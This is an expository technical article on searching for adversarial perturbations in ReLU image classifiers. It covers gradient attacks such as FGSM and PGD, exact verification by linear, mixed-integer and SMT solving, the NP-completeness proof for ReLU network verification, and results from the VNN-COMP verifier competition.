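# Exact and gradient-based search for adversarial perturbations: the fast gradient method, linear and mixed-integer programming, and the simplex method for ReLU networks

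## What a search for adversarial perturbations asks, and what its answer proves

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a neural network misclassify it. The input is usually an image. An attacker alters the pixels by amounts a person would barely notice, and the network assigns the altered image, called an adversarial example, to a different class. Such errors can matter outside the laboratory. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) mentions that minor vandalism can make an autonomous vehicle miss a stop sign.

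Procedures that search for adversarial perturbations differ in how much computation they need and in what their results prove. A gradient attack follows the slope of the network's loss, a measure of its error, towards inputs that the network is likely to get wrong. It is quick but may miss an adversarial example that exists. A complete solver treats the network as a system of equations and inequalities. Given enough time and exact arithmetic, it always returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. An incomplete verifier needs less computation because it works on a simplified version of the network. It proves robustness for some inputs and returns "unknown" for others.

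### Classifiers, margins and perturbation sets

A feedforward neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a non-linear function to each sum. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive z unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise.

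An input's activation pattern is the set of ReLUs that are active on it. For all inputs that share a pattern, each ReLU does the same thing, either copying its input or outputting 0, so the network is linear on those inputs (strictly, linear plus a constant). A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and every exact method relies on this.

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores to probabilities, which leaves their order unchanged. If f_y(x) is the score of the correct class y for input x, the margin is

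m(x) = f_y(x) − the largest f_k(x) among the other classes k.

A negative margin means that the network misclassifies the input. The perturbation set contains all permitted altered versions of a given input. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as robust at an input if and only if the lowest margin over the perturbation set is above zero, so a tie between two classes counts as a failure. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) does not count a tie as a failure. The two definitions differ only when the lowest margin is exactly zero.

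Most work on exact search allows every coordinate of the input to change by at most ε. This set of perturbations is called the l-infinity ball, and it is shaped like a box (a square for two inputs, a cube for three). Two linear inequalities per coordinate describe it, and Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, say it is popular because of this linearity. For images, the pixels must also stay within their valid range, say 0 to 1. A proof about the box covers only the perturbations inside it, and the box may not be a good model of "looks the same to a person". Tjeng and colleagues list the choice of a better set among the open problems.

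### A network small enough to solve by hand

The following network has two inputs and three ReLUs, so one can work out the truth about it on paper and compare any procedure's output with it. The inputs x1 and x2 start at (0, 0), and ε = 1, so the perturbation set is the square with corners (±1, ±1). The hidden units are

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 + 2)

There are two classes. The correct one has the score b + 0.5·h3 and the other has the score h1 + h2, which makes the margin

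m = b + 0.5·h3 − h1 − h2.

The constant b distinguishes two cases. In Case A it is −0.2, and in Case B it is +0.2.

| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 | Margin | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | b + 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | b | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | b | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | b + 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | b + 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

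Case A is vulnerable, since (1, 1) and (1, −1) are adversarial examples. Case B is robust, but checking five points does not prove it, because the square contains infinitely many others. The proof uses the fact that the margin is concave on the square. A function is concave if its value at any weighted average of two inputs is at least the same weighted average of its values at those inputs. The graph of a ReLU bends upwards, so −h1 and −h2 are concave. The unit h3 enters with a plus sign, which could make the margin non-concave, but x1 + 2 stays between 1 and 3 on the square, so h3 is always active there and contributes only a linear term.

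The margin is therefore concave on the whole square. Every point of the square is a weighted average of the four corners, so its margin is at least the same weighted average of the corner margins, which is at least the smallest corner margin. The lowest margin on the square is therefore at a corner, and it is −0.2 in Case A and 0.2 in Case B.

Troxell and colleagues use this idea to build test cases with known answers. They give the competing classes convex scores, evaluate the corners, and choose a constant that makes the lowest margin positive. The shortcut does not work for ordinary networks, because training does not generally produce a concave margin and the number of corners doubles with every input. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so its box has 2^784 corners, or roughly 10^236. General-purpose solvers also do not check for concavity.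 Troxell and colleagues ran five of them on 22 such test cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case, and none solved more than 19.

The example also shows how much of a network a solver can settle in advance. Over the square, the input of h1 ranges from −2.5 to 1.5, and so does that of h2. Both are unstable ReLUs, meaning that bounds on their inputs cannot show them to be always active or always inactive. The unit h3 is stable. Two unstable ReLUs allow four activation patterns, and all four occur in the square:

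| Active units | Margin within the pattern |
|---|---|
| h3 | b + 1 + 0.5·x1 |
| h1, h3 | b + 1.5 − 0.5·x1 − x2 |
| h2, h3 | b + 1.5 − 0.5·x1 + x2 |
| h1, h2, h3 | b + 2 − 1.5·x1 |

### Existence within ε and minimum distortion

One can ask whether a network has an adversarial example within a chosen distance ε of a given input. A solver reports SAT ("satisfiable") if it finds one and UNSAT if it proves that none exists. Computing the lowest margin between the correct score and the others over all permitted perturbations also answers the question, since its sign shows whether an adversarial example exists. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) defines a complete verifier as an algorithm that computes these lowest margins exactly. Repeating the query over a test set gives the adversarial error, which is the share of inputs that the network already misclassifies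 or that some permitted perturbation causes it to misclassify.

One can also search for the minimum distortion, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is more informative than the adversarial error at a fixed ε. Fixing ε requires deciding beforehand how much perturbation is acceptable, and two networks with equal adversarial error at that ε may differ widely in how much more perturbation their inputs would tolerate.

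In the example, we can find the minimum distortion by varying the square's half-width r. For r between 0.25 and 2, the margin at the two right-hand corners is b + 1.5 − 1.5·r, which reaches zero at r = 1 + b/1.5. The left-hand corners are still safe at that size, so the minimum distortion is 1 + b/1.5. This is 13/15 (about 0.867) in Case A and 17/15 (about 1.133) in Case B.

Some solvers minimise the distance directly, but any procedure that settles existence within ε can also find the minimum distortion by binary search. This works because the boxes are nested. An adversarial example within some ε also lies within every larger ε, and a proof for some ε covers every smaller one. For Case A the search can start from the interval between 0 and 1, since ε = 1 is known to admit an adversarial example, and test the midpoint each time:

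- ε = 0.5: none exists (lowest margin 0.55)
- ε = 0.75: none exists (0.175)
- ε = 0.875: found (−0.0125)
- ε = 0.8125: none exists (about 0.081)
- ε = 0.84375: none exists (about 0.034)

Five queries place the minimum distortion between 0.844 and 0.875. Each further query halves the interval, so ten in all bring it below 0.001.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex, an early complete solver, to apply this scheme to a small digit classifier. Their interval initially ran from 0 to the distance of an adversarial example that a gradient attack had found. Each call to Reluplex took a long time, so starting with a close example saved time. They stopped when the interval was narrower than 0.001.

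On real networks some queries run out of time or memory, so the search can't always halve the interval. Bosman and colleagues therefore ran two queries at different values of ε in parallel. If the larger ε is proved safe, the query at the smaller one is unnecessary, and if the smaller ε admits an adversarial example, the larger one does too. They searched a grid of 200 values between 0.001 and 0.399, with a limit of one hour per query. Across 2,301 pairs of network and image, 61 unresolved queries fell between the largest ε proved safe and the smallest with a known adversarial example. In those cases the minimum distortion is known only to lie within a gap wider than the grid spacing.

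### What a success proves and what a failure proves

Researchers use "incomplete" for two opposite shortcomings. A gradient attack is incomplete because it can miss an adversarial example that exists, while a verifier is incomplete if it can fail to prove a true claim.

An attack that finds an adversarial input proves that one exists, since anyone can run the network on that input and check the class, but an attack that finds none proves nothing. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this precise with a proposition that there are models for which a property is false but the attack reports "safe" with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

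Case A shows how this can happen with a very simple attack, random sampling. The adversarial examples in this case fill two small triangles at the right-hand corners, which make up 2 percent of the square. A hundred random points miss both triangles about 13 percent of the time. For small negative b, the triangles cover b²/2 of the square, so raising b from −0.2 to −0.01 shrinks them to one part in 20,000. Even a thousand random points then miss them about 95 percent of the time, though the network is still vulnerable. A failed attack would prove that there are no adversarial examples only with an added guarantee, for instance that any adversarial region has at least a certain size and that the search covers the box finely enough to hit it. Gradient attacks are far more effective than random sampling, but they also lack such a guarantee.

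An incomplete verifier replaces the network with a relaxation, a simpler problem whose solutions include all those of the real one. If the relaxed problem contains no misclassified input, neither does the real one. If it does contain one, that solution may be spurious, meaning that no actual input reproduces it. Some tools still print "no" or "violated" in this case, but a "no" from an incomplete verifier is inconclusive, as *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes.

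These guarantees are usually called soundness and completeness. Liu and colleagues call a solver sound if the property holds whenever the solver reports that it does. They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. All the verifiers in their survey are sound by design, but only some are complete.

The two incomplete kinds of search therefore bound the minimum distortion from opposite sides. An adversarial example at distance 0.3 shows that the minimum distortion is at most 0.3, and a proof that none exists within ε = 0.1 shows that it is at least 0.1. The experiments in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) computed the upper bound by running PGD (projected gradient descent, an iterated gradient attack) repeatedly at varying ε, and the lower bound by solving relaxations with linear programming.

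Either bound can differ noticeably from the true minimum distortion. On the 38 out of 90 l-infinity searches that Reluplex finished for an ordinarily trained network, Carlini and colleagues found an average attack distance of 0.042, against a true minimum of 0.038. The gap was much larger in Tjeng and colleagues' comparison on small digit classifiers, where the best lower bound from an incomplete verifier was less than half the true minimum.

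Adversarial error can also be bounded from below and above. For one digit classifier at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues report that PGD found adversarial examples for 4.11 percent of test inputs, counting those already misclassified. The best earlier incomplete verifier gave an upper bound of 5.82 percent. Their complete solver settled every input and found an exact error of 4.38 percent.

A time limit removes this advantage. Tjeng and colleagues stopped their solver after 1,200 seconds per input, and for another digit classifier they could establish only that the adversarial error lay between 14.36 and 30.81 percent. About a sixth of the test inputs remained "unknown". With the time limit, the solver was in effect an incomplete verifier, except that a longer run can still settle more inputs, while an incomplete verifier with a fixed relaxation would return the same "unknown" however long it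 ran.

| Method | What a "yes" proves | What a failure proves | Bound on minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | "Found": an adversarial example exists within ε | Nothing | Upper |
| Incomplete verifier | "Robust": none exists within ε | Nothing | Lower |
| Complete solver, run to the end | SAT: one exists. UNSAT: none exists | Does not occur | Both, as close as desired |
| Complete solver, stopped early | The same, for queries it finished | Nothing | Both, possibly with a wide gap |

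### Linear programs, mixed-integer programs and satisfiability solvers

Exact search borrows its machinery from older fields, and three kinds of problem recur.

Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression in real-valued variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. The permitted points form a region with flat sides. If the region is bounded and not empty, the best value occurs at one of its corners, and the simplex method finds it by moving from corner to neighbouring corner. Linear programs are easy compared with most optimisation problems, and solvers routinely handle very large ones. But linear constraints cannot represent a ReLU exactly. The permitted region of a linear program contains the midpoint between any two of its points. The graph of max(0, z) bends at zero, so the midpoint between a point on its flat part and one on its sloping part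 lies off the graph. One must therefore either fix the activation pattern, so that each ReLU becomes a straight line, or relax the graph into a region that contains it.

In a mixed-integer program, some of the variables must take whole-number values, often just 0 or 1. Such a variable can record whether a ReLU is active, which makes it possible to describe the network exactly. However, the solver may have to try many combinations of zeros and ones. It usually begins by dropping the whole-number requirement and solving the resulting linear program. It then splits the problem in two, setting a chosen variable to 0 in one part and to 1 in the other, and repeats this within each part. It discards any part whose linear program shows that it can't contain a better solution than the best found so far. Such problems are hard in the worst case, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of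 Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) cites speed-ups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s, from better algorithms and faster hardware combined.

A satisfiability solver takes a logical formula whose variables are true or false, and either finds an assignment that makes the formula true or proves that none exists. It tries a value for one variable, derives what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Pure logic cannot express an inequality such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5, so for neural networks researchers use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines the logical search with a solver for arithmetic. The logical part chooses which ReLUs are active, and the arithmetic part checks whether any input in the perturbation set is compatible with that choice and gives a wrong class. Reluplex is an SMT solver, but it handles ReLUs within the simplex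 method itself and splits on a ReLU only when it has to.

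## Why exact search is hard and exact procedures are few

The computation needed for an exact answer depends on how many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs a solver has to consider, and on whether it can rule out many at once.

### Counting activation patterns

Each of k unstable ReLUs can be active or inactive, which allows at most 2^k activation patterns. Within one pattern, the search is a linear program. Each active ReLU adds the constraint that its input is at least 0, each inactive one that its input is at most 0, and the margin is the linear expression to minimise. In the example network, the pattern with h1 and h3 active gives this problem:

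minimise b + 1.5 − 0.5·x1 − x2, subject to x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5, x1 − x2 ≤ 0.5 and the limits of the square.

The solution is the corner (1, 1), where the margin is b. Three more linear programs cover the other patterns, and the smallest of the four results is the lowest margin on the square. Ten unstable ReLUs could require 1,024 programs, and 300 could require about 2 × 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) noted in *Reluplex* that solvers that go through the cases one by one slow down this way in practice, so they can handle only very small networks.

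Usually far fewer patterns can occur, because all the ReLUs depend on the same inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches on at a flat boundary in the input space, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. The patterns correspond to the pieces into which these boundaries cut the space. For m boundaries without special alignments and d inputs, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the number of pieces as

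C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of m. Ten ReLUs on two inputs thus produce 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 patterns instead of 1,024. When m is much larger than d, the sum is roughly m^d/d!. When m is no larger than d, it equals 2^m and there is no saving. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and a few hundred unstable ReLUs falls into this second case.

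The formula counts patterns over the whole input space, and a small perturbation set contains fewer. If ε in the example is 0.4 instead of 1, h1 and h2 are both still unstable, but they cannot be active together because that would require x1 > 0.5, so only three of the four patterns remain. Bounds on single neurons do not rule out the fourth pattern. A solver can rule it out only by determining that the pattern's linear program has no solution.

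In deeper networks the boundaries bend where they meet those of earlier layers, and the maximum number of activation patterns grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number for random weights is much lower. For N neurons and input dimension d, with N at least d, it is at most (T·N)^d/d! per unit of input volume, where the constant T depends on the network's gradients and biases. They also trained networks on MNIST and counted the patterns on planes through the origin and two training images. The counts started near N²/2 and changed little over 20 passes through the training data. For three layers of 20 neurons, N²/2 is 1,800, while the number of on/off combinations is 2^60, or about 10^18. But these counts cover only two dimensions, and when d is in the hundreds, even the lower average is far too many patterns to list.

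### The proof that verification is NP-complete

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for all of them. The usual assumption, written P ≠ NP, is that no such algorithm exists.

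Katz and colleagues set out to prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Searching a box for an adversarial example is a problem of this kind. Their proof translates formulas from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into networks. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and". Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

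The translation gives each variable an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and assembles the formula from small pieces of network called gadgets:

- The negation gadget computes 1 − x.
- The clause gadget computes y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)), where q1, q2 and q3 are the literals. If all three are 0, y is 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1, so a clause with two or three true literals still counts only once.
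- The conjunction gadget adds up the y values, and an output constraint demands that the sum equal the number of clauses.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, illustrate the construction with a formula of four variables, here named a to d:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d).

The second clause, for instance, becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − ((1 − a) + b + (1 − c))). Three of the sixteen assignments give:

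| a, b, c, d | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only the last reaches the required sum of 3, and it does make the formula true.

A network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, and these would ruin the translation. If every input is 1/2, so is every literal. Each clause then adds up to 1.5 and outputs 1, so every formula appears satisfiable, including contradictory ones. To prevent this, Katz and colleagues attached one more gadget to each input,

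max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ),

with a very small δ, and required its output to lie between 0 and δ. They meant this to keep x within δ of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that it does not: at x = 2δ both terms are 0, which the constraint permits. In fact the output lies between 0 and δ for every x from 0 to 1. The gadget excludes nothing, and an input of all halves still passes.

Sälzer and Lange replaced the earlier gadget with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 and required the result to be 0. The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and 1/2, so the result is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. This matters for the contradiction "a and not a", written as (a or a or a) and (not a or not a or not a). Setting a to 0 or 1 gives a sum of 1, but a = 1/2 gives the required 2. The new gadget rejects 1/2, so the network correctly has no solution.

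The other half of the proof, that the problem belongs to NP, had a gap too. Katz and colleagues used the satisfying input as the certificate, because running the network once checks it. They did not show that a satisfiable instance always has such an input with few enough digits to check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange used the activation pattern instead. Given the pattern, a linear program finds the input in polynomial time, and standard results limit how many digits its solution needs. The same argument shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has.

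The problem is hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). The problem also remains hard when ε is small. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, for one-output networks with a single hidden layer, proving that the output stays below a threshold is hard on any region containing an open set, which includes any box around an image, however small.

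### What the theorem does and does not imply

If P ≠ NP, no exact procedure runs in polynomial time on every ReLU network. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that most networks are hard, or that any particular one is.

An adversarial example is quick to check, but showing that none exists is the complementary problem, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) describes as coNP-complete. If every robust network had a short, quickly checkable proof of robustness, NP would equal coNP, which few researchers expect. Some networks do have short proofs, such as the concavity argument for Case B. In general, though, the only known proof may be a record of every case the solver split off and refuted, and this record can grow exponentially.

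Verification can remain slow even when a network has few inputs. A network with ℓ layers, at most n neurons per hidden layer and d inputs has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, and one can solve the verification problem by checking each region. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the running time of this approach is essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

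Approximating the minimum distortion can also be hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) considered algorithms that return a guaranteed lower bound r on the minimum distortion r0, and measured their quality by the ratio r0/r. For l1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, they proved that no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons unless P = NP. Here o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows, and ln n is about 9.2 for 10,000 neurons. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is a fixed constant c between 0 and 1 such that no algorithm running in 2^(o(n^c)) time guarantees this ratio either.

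The proof starts from the set-cover problem, which is to find the fewest given sets that together contain every element. Each input stands for a set, and raising it from 0 to 1 selects that set. The output becomes positive only when the selected sets cover every element, and the l1 distance counts the selected sets. The l-infinity distance is the same whether one set is selected or all of them, so the proof does not apply to the l-infinity box. The construction also uses maximum and minimum nodes, which each take several ReLUs to build, so the constant in front of ln n depends on how one counts neurons. Froese and colleagues proved that approximating a network's maximum output, rather than a distance, within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

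### The SAT ReLU benchmark

Verifiers can be tested on networks built from this proof. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas for VNN-COMP, an annual competition between neural network verifiers. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. Each formula becomes a network whose single hidden layer has one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so the largest possible network has 700 ReLUs. One output must reach 1, which means that all clauses are true, and the other must not exceed 0, which restricts the inputs to 0 and 1. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark and its results.

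The benchmark can expose faulty solvers because the correct answers are known in advance. Tools earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one.

| Tool | Unsatisfiable, proved (of 50) | Satisfiable, input found (of 50) | Wrong answers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
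| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 | 890 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 | 840 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 | 0 | 510 |
| NNV | 0 | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 | 490 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 | 310 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 | −1,450 |
| Agate | 1 | 0 | 42 | −6,290 |

ACT, NNV, n2v and SobolBox found nearly every satisfying input but proved at most one formula unsatisfiable. The theorem is about how running time grows with problem size, so it does not conflict with the four perfect scores from other tools. A random formula with 100 variables is small for an ordinary satisfiability solver.

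### Practical requirements

Only thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. Exact procedures are few partly because the problem is hard in the worst case, and partly because they need more information and more favourable conditions than attacks do.

An exact procedure requires every weight in the network, because each weight becomes a coefficient in its constraints. But Weng and colleagues cite attacks that work without access to the network's architecture or parameters. Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can therefore attack it but cannot verify it exactly.

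The solver must also be able to represent every layer. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) limits its comparison of exact methods to piecewise-linear networks, which can include fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several values), but not smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks*, exact verification of networks with smooth functions falls outside the classical complexity classes. Some solvers, including the 2026 winner α,β-CROWN, handle these functions by bounding them and splitting the problem into smaller parts.

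Linear constraints must describe the perturbation set as well. Weng and colleagues note that Reluplex could find minimum distortions in l-infinity distance, and with an extension in l1, but not easily in other norms. Image rotations and sentence rewordings do not form a simple box of pixel or word changes. Two of the competition's benchmarks work around this. One places a generative network in front of a digit classifier, and the solver searches over the generator's inputs, which control how the image is sheared. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The other converts sentences into vectors of 30 numbers and draws the smallest box around a sentence's known rewordings. This box can contain points that match no sentence and can miss rewordings that nobody generated.

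Finally, exact search can be very slow. Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex could need a few hours for one query on a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons, whereas a gradient step on such a network takes milliseconds at most. These networks come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. According to Ladner and colleagues, the standard ACAS Xu queries originally took between seconds and days to solve, and some never finished. In 2026 they set a limit of 116 seconds per query, and the fastest tools proved many of the queries in about two seconds.

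### Trained networks are not worst cases

The hardness proof relies on a network built to encode a logical formula, and the ReLUs in a trained classifier need not interact in the same way. Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex could ignore or discard many ReLUs during the search, which shrank the search space by a factor of ten or more. Bounds computed before the search can also show that many ReLUs are stable. Approximation can also work better than its worst case. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' fast lower bounds came within a factor of two to three of the exact minimum distortion and took less than a ten-thousandth of Reluplex's time.

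If the hard networks relied on exact coincidences among their weights, a little noise would make them easy to verify. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests this possibility with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary picks a problem, random noise perturbs its numbers, and one averages the running time over the noise. Smoothed analysis explains why the simplex method is fast in practice even though it is slow in the worst case.

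Soltanalian proved that exact verification has no such general guarantee. The proof encodes two kinds of 3-SAT formula as networks: satisfiable formulas, and formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. Telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard. The maximum outputs of their networks lie on opposite sides of a threshold, and the gap between them grows in proportion to the number of clauses, m. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 to every weight and bias therefore changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A verifier with polynomial average running time on all such noisy networks would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. However, an adversary chooses the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

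Most queries on trained networks are manageable, but some are not. For a new benchmark in 2026, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained specifically to be provably robust, using 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, as Ladner and colleagues report. Run one after another, the timeouts alone would take almost 35 days. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the timeout rate at ε = 2/255 was 6.6 percent for the narrower network and 14.3 percent for the wider one, but at ε = 8/255 it was about 1.3 percent for both widths.

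## The fast gradient method, its iterated forms, and what they miss

Gradient attacks avoid the case-by-case search that makes exact procedures slow, and they usually succeed within a few steps against ordinarily trained networks. But measuring how many adversarial examples an attack misses requires exact answers for comparison, and complete solvers have provided these only since 2017, mostly for small networks.

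### Deriving the sign step

Let J(x) be the loss at input x, and let g be its gradient, which lists the slope of the loss along each of the n input coordinates. For a small perturbation η,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g1·η1 + g2·η2 + … + gn·ηn.

In the l-infinity ball, each ηi can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others are, so one can maximise each term separately. The largest possible value of gi·ηi is ε·|gi|. It occurs at ηi = ε if the slope is positive and at ηi = −ε if it is negative. Together, these choices give

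x' = x + ε·sign(g),

where sign returns 1, −1 or 0. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this step and named it the fast gradient sign method. For images, one then clips the pixels to their valid range.

The method needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute all n slopes. The backward pass uses backpropagation, as training does, so anyone who can train a network can run the attack.

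The fast gradient step is optimal for a two-class linear classifier. In logistic regression with weights w, constant c and label y = 1 or −1, the loss depends only on y·(w·x + c) and rises as this quantity falls. The step lowers it by ε·(|w1| + … + |wn|), and no permitted perturbation can lower it further. If the step does not change the class, the classifier is therefore robust to every permitted perturbation of x.

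With more than two classes, one step may not be enough even for a linear classifier. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. Its gradient averages over all the wrong classes, so the resulting direction may not be the best one against any of them. An exact answer requires a separate step against each wrong class, or nine steps when classifying the ten digits.

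The same reasoning applies to a ReLU network if every ReLU is stable over the box, because the network is then linear there. In the example network, this holds up to ε = 0.25, and the step moves left from (0, 0) and finds the lowest margin. The step still happens to find the lowest margin up to ε = 0.5, but for larger boxes the lowest margin is at the right-hand corners.

### The results of 2014

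Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the method to support their argument that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. Many researchers had instead blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Suppose a linear classifier has 784 inputs and each weight is 0.05 or −0.05. With ε = 0.25, the sign step changes the score by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. Random changes of ±0.25 mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.35. If deep networks are close enough to linear, a step designed for linear models should fool them too.

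Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results, where confidence is the average probability that the model gave to its wrong answers:

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

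A softmax classifier is the many-class version of logistic regression, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. The logistic regression model had an error of 1.6 percent on unperturbed images. The ε values for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are not comparable, because the MNIST pixels ran from 0 to 1, while preprocessing had rescaled the CIFAR-10 images to a standard deviation of about 0.5. An ε of 0.25 is large by later standards, although people can still read the digits.

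Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a maxout network on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss after a sign step, an early form of adversarial training. The error on fast-gradient examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with two kinds of random noise of the same size barely helped, with errors of 86.2 and 90.4 percent. However, the 17.9 percent measures resistance only to the attack used in training. Carlini and colleagues point out that stronger attacks can still find adversarial examples for networks trained this way.

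### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient method relies on a single linear approximation for the whole box. PGD takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x(k+1) = clip(x(k) + α·sign(gradient of the loss at x(k))).

Clipping performs the projection by setting any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the nearest permitted value. Some papers call the iterated procedure the basic iterative method or iterated FGSM. It can start at the original input or at a random point in the box. A random restart repeats the run from a new random point, and the attack succeeds if any run does.

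Each step requires one forward and one backward pass. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, note that researchers have long recommended at least 1,000 steps per image. Attacking the whole test set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with that many steps per image takes as many passes as training on ImageNet for 100 epochs.

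Successful attacks rarely need that many steps. On an undefended ImageNet classifier with ε = 4/255 and steps of ε/4, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), most inputs of an ordinarily trained model failed after the first update of a 20-step attack. For a model trained adversarially at the same ε, failures were spread across the steps, and for one trained at twice that ε, many inputs survived all 20.

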